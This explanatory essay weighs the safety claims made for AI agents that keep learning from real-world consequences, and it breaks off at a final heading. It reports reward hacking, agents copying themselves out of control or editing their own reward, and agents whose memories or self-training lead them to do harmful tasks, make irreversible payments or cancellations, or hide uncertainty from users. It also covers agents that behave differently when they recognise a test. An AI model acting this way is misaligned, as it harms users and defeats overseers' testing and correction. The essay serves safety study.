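# Are AI agents that learn from real-world consequences safer?

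## The three safety claims and the agents they concern

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a score for the result. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Such agents have beaten the best human players at Go and StarCraft II, games with fixed rules and a clear winner. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes extending the method beyond games and making it the main way to build general-purpose AI. Silver was then at Google DeepMind, where he had helped build the Go program AlphaGo. Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

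They use the term "experiential agent" for an AI that keeps learning over a long period from the observed results of its own actions. They accept that such agents would make some dangers worse, but they also claim three safety benefits: an agent can notice that it is causing harm and adapt, people can revise its reward along the way, and learning from the physical world takes time.

### Reinforcement learning in one example

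One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a fitness assistant. It runs on a user's phone and reads data from a watch. Its actions include suggesting a run, recommending a gym and staying silent. Its observations are the user's heart rate, hours of sleep, steps and replies. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action. A separate procedure, the reward function, turns what happened into one number. It might give points for a lower resting heart rate, for sleep and for steps. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more points over time.

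Rewards often come late. A hard session on Monday evening may spoil that night's sleep and lose the agent points, while the benefit to the user's resting heart rate takes months to show. So the agent also learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, which it uses when it plans. Each time a real reward arrives, the learning algorithm moves the estimate a little towards what actually happened.

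An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts reward. Engineers often set it with a discount factor, a number just below one that shrinks a reward once for every day of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a point that arrives in 90 days is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a point today, so the assistant has almost no reason to suggest the hard session. With 0.99, the same point is worth about 0.4, and the session may be worth suggesting. Silver and Sutton want long horizons. They describe agents that pursue a goal over months or years and accept short-term harm if it leads to a higher total reward.

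Training of this kind can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not want. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that scored points by spinning in circles when its designers wanted it to follow the course. A fitness assistant could similarly raise a user's step count by getting the step counter attached to a paint shaker.

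Goal misgeneralisation means learning an aim that matched the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. It can happen even when the reward function is exactly what the designer intended. Byrnes attributes it to the agent planning with its value function, which is only an approximation fitted to past situations. As an example, he notes that many people refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, although the brain's own reward for taking it would be high. Refusing seems sensible from the person's side, but a designer who had counted on that reward to steer the person's behaviour would find that it no longer did.

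A real reward corrects the value function for later decisions, but for some plans that correction may come too late. Byrnes mentions an agent that copies itself out of its developers' control, or one that edits its own reward function.

### What Silver and Sutton propose

They object to where rewards come from now. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes how developers make a chatbot. They train a language model to predict text, then have people give feedback on its answers, sometimes just a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which pushes the model towards answers people like. That last step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is a form of approval training, which means training on people's judgements of an output before anyone knows its consequences.

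Silver and Sutton call such judgements human prejudgement. An expert judges the health agent's advice, but nobody checks whether the patient got better. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits the agent's performance, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. The usual example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts commenting on the game thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be key to AlphaGo's victory. Kahn notes that human raters might well have given it a thumbs-down.

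They want to replace prejudgement with grounded rewards, which are computed from measured events in the world. A language tutor could earn reward based on the student's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could earn it based on measurements of tensile strength. Outcome training means training an agent on what someone measured after it acted. Their long list of possible signals includes health metrics and error rates, but also profit, likes and power.

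People can supply grounded rewards too. If a user eats a cake made from the assistant's recipe and reports that it was tasty, Silver and Sutton count the report as grounded, because it measures a consequence of the recipe. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging it. So approval training and outcome training can both use human opinions, but approval training collects them before the consequences occur and outcome training collects them afterward.

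The same feedback can be grounded for one consequence and a prejudgement for another. A rating given after the user finishes the cake is grounded for its taste, but it is a prejudgement about what eating a cake every day will do to their weight, because that hasn't happened yet. The longer a harm takes to appear, the more of people's ordinary feedback will be prejudgement with respect to it.

The other half of the proposal is what Silver and Sutton call streams. Present systems mostly work in short episodes, and little carries over from one conversation to the next. An experiential agent would have a single stream of actions and observations lasting months or years, and would keep adapting throughout. They don't require a particular mechanism for this. Developers' software may update the weights of the agent's neural network, or the agent may adapt to feedback in its working context while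 the weights stay fixed.

Outcome training and continual learning can occur separately. A developer can train a coding model on whether its programs run, then freeze it and sell it; that model has had outcome training but is not an experiential agent. A chatbot that updated itself every night on the day's thumbs-up ratings would keep learning, but from approval rather than outcomes. AlphaProof, the mathematics system that Silver and Sutton offer as an early sign of the new era, shows how far outcome training alone can go. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Evidence about how outcome training affects safety therefore does not settle how continual learning affects it.

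They acknowledge that an agent that maximised a single grounded signal would be hard to direct. To address this, they suggest using a neural network as the reward function. The network would pick and combine signals to suit the user's stated goal, and users' feedback would then adjust it. They describe these two nested learning loops as bi-level optimisation.

### The risks they concede and the benefits they claim

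The safety discussion takes up less than a page at the end of the paper and opens with the risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities, by default, to intervene, so they require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". Moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may also make AI systems harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton write that experiential learning "will increase certain safety risks" and that a safe transition needs more research. They then list safety benefits that the approach "may" provide.

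The claim about noticing harm has two parts. The first is that an agent that keeps learning can cope with a changed world, for instance by working around broken hardware or adjusting to the upheaval of a pandemic. This is mostly a claim about competence, since an agent with a bad aim would also benefit from working around obstacles. The second part, which the paper presents as perhaps more important, bears directly on safety: the agent "could recognise when its behaviour is triggering human concern, dissatisfaction, or distress" and change what it does. This is only a possibility, because an agent that recognises distress will act on it only if something in its reward or training makes it do so.

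On revisable rewards, they write that "misaligned reward functions can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". Their example is the thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. Signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward function before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and adjust them when somebody games the system, and add that, as with human goal-setting, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". "Often" and "incrementally" are equally important qualifications, because correction in small steps helps only if the early mistakes are small enough to survive. The claim also covers only the reward function. If an agent has misgeneralised from a correct reward function, there is no error in that function to fix.

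The third benefit is that learning from real-world experience takes time. Progress that depends on it has to wait for actions to run their course, as a new drug has to wait for its trials, and this "may provide a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement". This is the most cautious of the three claims, and it differs in kind because it concerns the pace of progress rather than whether any particular agent behaves well. A slower pace would give people more time.

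### What the agents would be safer than

Each of the three safety claims compares experiential agents with a different kind of system. An experiential agent might be safer than an AI that no longer learns, an AI trained on approval, or an agent with a single fixed reward. An argument could establish one of these claims without establishing the others.

Silver and Sutton claim that an agent can notice harm and adapt, and they compare it with a "fixed AI system", one that no longer learns. That fairly describes a trained model by itself, but when the model is in use, the company's staff can read complaints, withdraw it and train another. The practical comparison is therefore between an agent that corrects itself and a fixed model that people correct, probably more slowly but with a chance to test the new version before anyone relies on it.

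The claim about revisable rewards compares them with the single fixed reward of the paperclip maximiser. That is easy to improve on, because a reward that people can revise is very likely better than one that nobody can, provided the agent does not interfere with the revisions.

The unstated alternative in the claim about physical time is an AI that improves through computation alone, so none of the three comparisons fits. AlphaProof is closer to that alternative than to the drug trial.

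They criticise approval training at greater length than any other method, but their objection is that it limits what agents can achieve. They never say in the paper that it makes agents less safe. They could have argued that an agent judged on results has less to gain from flattering its raters, but they don't. Silver came nearer to a general comparison on a Google DeepMind podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. After saying that he did not want to claim to have the answers, he said that some versions of the approach might "be more adaptive and therefore safer than what we have today". "What we have today" mostly meant language models that developers had trained partly on approval and then frozen, so his remark combines two of the comparisons.

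Byrnes also disagrees about that baseline. He thinks a language model gets most of its behaviour from human writing, so if it seems kind, there is some reason to believe it is. An agent that learned mainly from reward would not inherit its behaviour this way. If he is right, moving away from human data removes a source of safety as well as a limit on performance. How much this counts against a real system would depend on how much human data its developers kept, and Silver and Sutton say only that experience should become the dominant source.

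Byrnes, who has worked for years on aligning this type of agent, is the proposal's main critic. He shares its authors' expectation that powerful AI will be built on reinforcement learning, but he argues that every reward function their scheme could choose would give a sufficiently capable agent reason to deceive or coerce people, so choosing among them flexibly does not help.

### What the authors have done since

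Both men have since set up companies to build agents that learn from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company incorporated in November 2025. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, this was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's AI firm, to found Oak Lab, as BetaKit reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Their stated goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his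 own* contrasts this agent with today's leading models, which are trained once and then do not change.

The two companies differ over simulation, and the difference bears on safety. Sutton and Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Silver told WIRED, for *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, that he plans to place agents inside simulations, partly so that researchers can watch how the agents treat others. A simulated trial can run as fast as the computers allow, so the brake that Silver and Sutton described together would slow Sutton's agents more than Silver's.

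## How an agent would notice harm and change course

Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could recognise distress and change its behaviour. This would take five steps: the harm produces a signal, the agent observes the signal, the agent traces it to its own actions, the harm counts against the agent's reward, and the policy changes before the damage is permanent. If any step fails, the whole process fails. For example, if each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work only about a third of the time.

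### Where the loop can break

An agent gets feedback easily when its action has a quick and visible effect. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion assistant at the Chinese technology company Tencent. More than 10,000 programmers used it each day, each making about 273 requests, and its developers could see within minutes or hours what code a programmer had kept. An agent has much less to learn from when harm is slow. If a fitness assistant's running plan wears down a user's knee over a year, the assistant will see good numbers for most of that year.

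A quick signal of harm doesn't help if the agent can't see it, and harm to people other than the user is especially easy to miss. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a standard test of retail customer-service agents. When the search tool returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. That person wasn't part of the conversation, so they couldn't object.

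In another of their experiments, a user asked for an irreversible action, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, when two reservations matched the name. When the search tool showed one reservation but gave a count of two, the newest Claude and GPT models looked up the other one and stopped, never cancelling. When the tool returned one reservation with no sign of another, the same models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs, about as often as when there really was only one. Zhao and colleagues also prove more generally that an agent will act without asking equally often in two situations if nothing it can look up differs between them. A more capable agent may make better use of the signals it gets, but greater capability can't make up for a missing signal.

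Tracing a harm to its cause works best when one action leads promptly to one result, but many harms have several possible causes. If the fitness assistant's user sleeps badly, the reason may be yesterday's hard session, a new baby or a late coffee. An agent that advises thousands of people could vary its advice at random and compare the groups, as a clinical trial does, although some people would then get the harmful advice. An agent with a single user has much less data to compare. Dong and colleagues list tracing as an open problem for programming work that lasts days or weeks, where it is hard to tell which of the assistant's suggestions affected the final code.

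Complaints can also point to the wrong cause. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents with users who blamed them for faults they had not caused, and the agents often damaged correct work in response. A check that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this over-correction by about 72%.

Even when an agent correctly traces a harm to its own actions, it will learn to change course only if the harm lowers its reward. The fitness assistant's reward doesn't include knee pain, so an injury affects the score only once the user starts walking less.

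The policy then has to change in the right direction and soon enough. Learning algorithms usually move in small steps, so a rare harm may have to happen several times before the agent's behaviour changes. An agent that adapts by saving notes to itself can change faster, but it may apply a note too widely. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent with a note, saved after a harmless deletion, that the user valued speed. The agent sent $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten runs with the note and in none without it. Further learning may also weaken an agent's earlier safety training.

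### Correction delay

The correction delay is the time from when a harmful behaviour starts to when it changes. If the harm happens at a steady rate, the total harm is the harm per day multiplied by the correction delay.

Suppose a health agent starts giving advice that harms 100 people a day. The harm takes 30 days to show, and tracing it to the advice and correcting the advice takes 10 more. By then the advice has harmed 4,000 people, 3,000 of whom don't know it yet because the harm hasn't shown. With a total delay of two days, the advice would have harmed 200.

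The same calculation applies to a fixed model that people have to recall and retrain. So on this measure, continual learning is safer only if the agent corrects itself sooner than the company's staff would have corrected a fixed model. For slow harms the difference may be small. Neither the agent nor the staff can learn anything from the outcomes in the first 30 days, and if the agent then corrects itself in one day instead of 10, the advice still harms 3,100 people. Staff can also withdraw the advice as soon as they suspect it, before they know what is wrong with it, while an agent may have no reason to do so.

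The calculation leaves out how often harmful behaviours start. A company can test a fixed model before releasing it, but an agent that keeps learning may develop a new fault at any time. Suppose, in another invented case, that the fixed model develops one fault a year and staff take 40 days to correct it, while the agent develops 25 and corrects each in two days. If each fault harms 100 people a day until it is corrected, the agent harms 5,000 people a year and the fixed model harms 4,000.

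Safety also depends on whether agents share what they learn. If 10,000 personal assistants learn separately, each has to discover a fault by harming its own user. If the developer pools their experience, lessons from harm to a few users could protect the rest, but a wrong lesson would spread to every assistant.

### How fixed models get worse

The best argument for continual learning is that a model that stays the same can become badly suited to its work as the world changes. Some of the clearest measurements of this come from medicine. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, without anyone retraining them or changing their settings. Such systems are often scored by AUROC, the probability that the system assigns a higher risk to a random patient who goes on to have the predicted outcome than to a random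 patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1.

| What the system predicts | Time until the outcome is available | AUROC before deployment | AUROC from month six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 | 0.79 |

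The fall in the clinic system is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three falls are clearer. In the two systems for acutely ill patients, the predicted risks became unreliable within months, although the systems still ranked patients about as well as before. Unreliable risk scores can seriously harm patients on a ward where staff respond when a score crosses a threshold.

Kopanitsa found that the decline was associated much more with missing and late data than with changes in the patients, but could not show that the data problems caused it. A system that kept learning might have adapted to the gaps. But staff could also have noticed them as they appeared, weeks before some of the outcomes were known, and repairing the data feed may be better than training a model to work without the missing data.

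The pandemic, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, caused a similar problem. It brought new diagnosis codes, and models trained on the older codes did worse from 2020 onwards, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*.

Some evidence suggests that updating helps. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They then replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020 as if the model had been in use. During the pandemic, a version updated when software detected a shift in the incoming data did better than a version left alone. Updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data worked best, and the 60-day window allowed for delays in recording outcomes.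 Training for longer on the new data made the model forget older patterns. Because no doctor acted on the predictions, the replay can't show how updating works when a model's output changes patients' care and therefore the data it learns from next.

Dong and colleagues trained Tencent's live code assistant on the code that programmers ended up with after accepting, editing or ignoring its suggestions. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The rise was an improvement on a model that had learned only from older human data, not a recovery by a model that had got worse. Engineers were also improving the training process throughout, and they filtered the data before the model learned from it, removing material such as malicious code and passwords.

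In both cases, people decided what the system would learn from. The results are good evidence that updating a model works better than leaving it unchanged, but much weaker evidence that an agent can correct itself faster or better than staff can correct a model by retraining it. Neither system had to detect that it was upsetting anyone.

### Knowing about distress and having a reason to stop

Byrnes argues that observing other people gives an agent facts but no motive. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream can learn what he wants and what he will get, but this won't make them want to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. He says the same of facts about what other people think and feel, noting that hunters and soldiers use such facts to kill. On this view, an agent could learn that its user is distressed and carry on. Byrnes thinks people tend to expect otherwise because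 most people have innate social drives that make others' feelings matter to them. Nobody yet knows how to write those drives into a reward function.

Before Byrnes wrote his critique, Silver had described on the podcast a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being, and which would change the combination of signals it was maximising if people showed distress. If distress lowers the reward, the agent has a reason to stop. The argument about facts and motives therefore doesn't refute this version of the proposal, but it does show that any safety comes from the choice of reward rather than from the agent's awareness of its surroundings.

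Silver's answer gives the agent a reason to reduce measured distress, which is not quite the same as avoiding harm. The penalty for distress may be too small to change what the agent does. For example, if pushy advice earns the fitness assistant 8 points for extra steps and loses it 5 for the user's irritation, the assistant will keep giving it. The measurement may also cover only the user's distress and leave out everyone else's.

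Distress is an unreliable guide to harm. Advice to stop drinking can upset a patient who badly needs to hear it, and an agent that avoided causing any displeasure would stop giving it. Byrnes adds that an agent could score well by coercing or altering people so that they show less distress, which becomes a more serious worry as agents become more capable.

The objection is weaker for an agent that starts out as a language model, because it might already have learned from human writing a tendency to stop when someone is upset. It is unclear how much of that tendency would survive years of learning from reward.

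### Actions that cannot be undone

Learning from a consequence helps only if the agent can act differently next time. In the comments under his post, Byrnes accepts that continual learning deals with most unfamiliar situations, since a situation stops being unfamiliar once the agent has tried it, but he makes an exception for irreversible actions. A penalty for distress doesn't solve this problem, because the agent receives it only after acting.

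Older test environments for reinforcement learning mostly hid the problem of irreversible mistakes, because a program that loses at Go or an Atari game just starts again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that most of the theory also assumes a learner can make up for any mistake later. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem shows what happens without that assumption. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no evidence about which is which. It can only guess, and by the time it learns anything, the choice is permanent. Trial and error alone therefore can't guarantee safety.

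Plaut and colleagues add a mentor that the agent can ask what to do. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor can fall towards zero over time, while it asks less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. The guarantee also gets much weaker as situations become more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps is proportional to T raised to the power −1/(2n + 2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10.

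A mentor may not always be available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the agent the option of doing nothing. Doing nothing always earns zero, while acting can earn at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations. The paper proves that an agent that begins by acting no matter how unfamiliar the situation is can have an infinite expected loss in the worst case. The paper's algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and over time it does nearly as well as possible. But if every situation is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn, because it learns nothing by doing nothing and a single attempt may be ruinous.

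Silver and Sutton want agents to explore the real world and discover behaviours radically different from anything people would think of, but caution helps least in those cases. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, for instance when a surgical robot is halfway through an operation.

Researchers have made more progress where they can state the danger precisely. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which an agent considers a sample of possible models of how its surroundings behave and must satisfy the safety limits under all of them. Under certain conditions, this keeps the agent safe with high probability throughout learning, and the researchers have tried the method on real robots. A theorem in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for learning from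 people's feedback. Over T rounds of training, every policy the agent tries stays within its limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where δ is a small allowance for failure in each round. If δ is one in a million, the probability that all of the first thousand rounds are safe is at least 99.9%.

An agent can also make its early mistakes where they do no harm. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies under safety constraints in simulation, then ran them directly on a humanoid robot and a small drone. These methods all enforce limits set in advance, such as keeping a drone clear of obstacles. It is much harder to define a limit for the harm that advice might do to someone's life.

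Agents that work through software can do permanent damage with ordinary actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives deleted records, sent messages and payments as examples. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs; acting at random would achieve at most 25%. Some agents recognised the problem only after they had acted. When a user asked them to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled it, found no suitable replacement and then reported the difficulty, leaving the traveller without a flight. An agent that learned from this might serve the next traveller better. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the flight-reservation results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that current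 models are much better at stopping when a warning is in view.

Even a better model can't recover a record it has permanently deleted. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by how far anyone can undo them, and argues that only changes to the tools can reduce the harm from irreversible ones. Developers could, for example, make actions reversible by default or postpone the irreversible step to the end of a task.

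Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older models a tool that could restore whatever they had cancelled or deleted. Models that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve models acted even though the search had counted a second matching record, and 11 of those told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Users could have reversed a mistake, but often wouldn't have known there might be one.

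## Testing an agent that keeps learning

A safety test measures how a system behaves on the day of the test. For a fixed model, the result stays useful as long as people use the model in much the same way. An agent that keeps learning may act differently a month later, and the old result can't show by how much. If 10,000 people use a fitness assistant and each copy learns from its own user, the developer also has 10,000 different agents to test, and testing one gives little information about the others.

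This would matter less if learning mostly made agents safer. Two research groups have studied how learning affects agents built on language models, which developers usually train to refuse harmful requests. Experience can weaken that training by changing the model's weights, filling its memory, or adding tools and procedures the agent has made.

### Memories of harmless work

Memory allows the cleanest experiment because researchers can add it without changing the model. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, which is not the paper on retail agents, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models written memories of harmless past tasks. Web agents drew their memories from 812 tasks on realistic shopping sites, forums and other websites, and household agents drew theirs from 269 chores in a simulated home. For each new task, software added the three most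 relevant memories to the model's instructions. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, and another language model judged the results. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each agent carried out without and with memories.

| Model | Browser tasks (100) | Other web tasks (657) | Household tasks (269) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
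| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Harm rose in all 21 comparisons. Some of the increases are small enough to be due to chance. For example, Claude's increase on the browser tasks amounts to six tasks. But it is very unlikely that harm would rise in all 21 comparisons by chance alone.

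Longer instructions can also make a language model less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length was the cause by replacing the memories with extra general instructions of about the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 37% with no memories and 51% with memories it had collected as it worked. So the content of the memories mattered. Household agents also did more harm when they retrieved seven or nine memories than when they retrieved one or three.

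According to the paper, this happened because the memories recorded how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Three annotators examined cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o's browser tasks, they attributed 50% of cases to general routines and 45% to actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The other 5% came from memories that helped the agent format its answer correctly. This last cause was more common in the household tasks, where it accounted for 39% of Claude's cases. Part of the measured loss of safety may therefore come from the agent getting better at completing tasks, rather than becoming more willing to do harm.

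When the agents added memories as they worked, harm rose early and didn't fall back with more experience. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B went from carrying out about 52% of harmful web tasks to just over 55%. The increase is only about 20 of the 657 tasks, so it is weak evidence that the agent kept getting less safe, but there is no sign that it got safer either.

Since real users sometimes make harmful requests, the researchers also let agents gather experience from 50 harmful tasks. Harm kept rising when the memories showed the agent carrying out these tasks, but it rose much less when they included refusals, even if they also included examples of the agent complying. With refusals in memory, however, the GPT-4o agent completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had started refusing some of those too.

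These results are strong evidence that learning from ordinary success doesn't keep an agent safe by default. They are weaker evidence about the agent Silver and Sutton describe, which would also get signals of human distress. The refusal memories come closest to such signals, and they made the agent safer but somewhat less useful. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may retain their safety training better.

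### Weights, tools and procedures

An earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), compared several ways for an agent to change itself and found an even larger effect of memory in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked. With those strategies in its instructions, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

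Memories can also make an agent act unsafely when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of what had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent whose past successes involved reassuring people told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The seven models tested acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with the memories, and in none without them. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the figure measures how easily such memories mislead a model, not how often real work would produce them.

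A simulated customer-service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable in the first five tests, then suddenly got much worse at round 60. The logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. If a developer tests an agent every 30 days and a fault like this appears at a random moment, the agent will have the fault for 15 days on average before the next test, which may not catch it.

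Changes to weights had more gradual effects. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested after this training was less safe than before, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. They tested two models every ten steps, and both became gradually less safe over 200 steps. Some of these models had learned to predict text but had not yet had safety training, so they had less safe behaviour to lose. SEAgent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had failed, is a clearer case. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before the training, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked the links.

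Sutton thinks catastrophic forgetting, one cause of such losses, is "totally curable", Sequoia Capital reports. It happens when new training erases what a network learned earlier. He bases his optimism on the ideas behind continual backprop, a training algorithm that he and Javed favour. A cure might protect safety training when the weights change. It wouldn't prevent losses caused by memories, because the models in the memory experiments kept the same weights and so forgot nothing.

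An agent's tools can be unsafe too. Shao and colleagues had agents write a small program for one task and then gave them a similar task with a security risk. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack an archive file, then receive an archive containing a path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the program was faulty or because they used a sound program without the necessary checks. This rate has no before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show that reusing tools is worse than writing new ones. The agents did even worse when they took in software from outside. The best of six models rejected only 7% of popular projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code.

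The last route was the agent's working procedure, which software revised over 20 rounds to make a Qwen2.5-72B agent better at coding problems. In the final version, the agent made three attempts at each problem and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous. The agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

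Simple remedies helped to very different degrees. An instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Telling agents to check outside software for danger raised the best model's rejection rate from 7% to 69%. Further safety training after Absolute Zero raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Developers therefore can't count on repairing an agent after it has learned, and it is safer to look for the damage before the agent is in use.

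### Watching agents in a simulation

Silver's plan to raise agents in simulations offers a way to test them. He told WIRED in April 2026 that researchers could watch how the agents treat others, including intelligences weaker than themselves.

The plans of Silver's company make the proposal more important. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post by its investors Huang and Lin, describes an agent that learns with no human data, in "a world built to teach it". Such an agent would have no safety training for experience to erode, but it wouldn't have picked up any human decency from text either. Its conduct would have to come from what it learned in the simulation. Another investor's post, Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), bases its case for safety on Silver's seriousness and mentions no test.

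Unlike ordinary testing, a simulation can test how an agent learns as well as how it behaves on one day. Researchers can give many copies of the agent different experiences over simulated years and see which copies become harmful. They can then rewind a copy to just before it changed and find out what caused the change.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each through a separate simulated year, and none turns harmful. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful copies is below 3 in 1,000. If the developer then releases 10,000 copies, as many as 30 could still be harmful. That limit holds only if the simulated years resemble what the released agents will live through.

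Good treatment of weaker agents is also hard to interpret. An agent may be kind because it has come to care about others, or because its simulated world rewards cooperation. To tell these apart, researchers would have to create situations in which the agent would gain from cruelty and nobody would punish it. An agent that is still learning might learn cruelty from the test, so they should test a copy and then discard it.

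The real world will also offer the agent options that the simulation left out, such as hiring people or renting servers to run more copies of itself. Testers can't learn what the agent would do with these options by watching it in a simulation that lacks them. If Sutton is right that the world is far more complex than any simulator, there will probably be many such gaps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with agents that learn only from recorded data, which may behave unpredictably if the real setting differs even slightly from the recordings.

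An agent may also behave differently because it can tell it is in a simulation. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* mention that the testing company Andon Labs found Claude "ruthless" in simulated businesses, while GPT models played fair. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, blames a training technique called inoculation prompting, which he thinks taught Claude that tests are games in which breaking the rules is fine. If he is right, Claude would behave better in a real business than it did in the simulation. But Dalrymple adds that an AI can never be confident that it isn't in a simulation, so a model with this habit might break rules in the real world because it mistakes it for a test.

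The opposite error, passing an unsafe agent, is more dangerous for Silver's argument. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass any simulation it recognised as one. Agents trained without human data would have an advantage here, since they wouldn't have read about AI testing and might not suspect that a world existed outside the simulation. They would lose that advantage soon after release, as they learned how the real world differs from the simulation. The simulation results would also go out of date, like those of any other test, because the agents would keep learning.

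### Agreeing changes in advance

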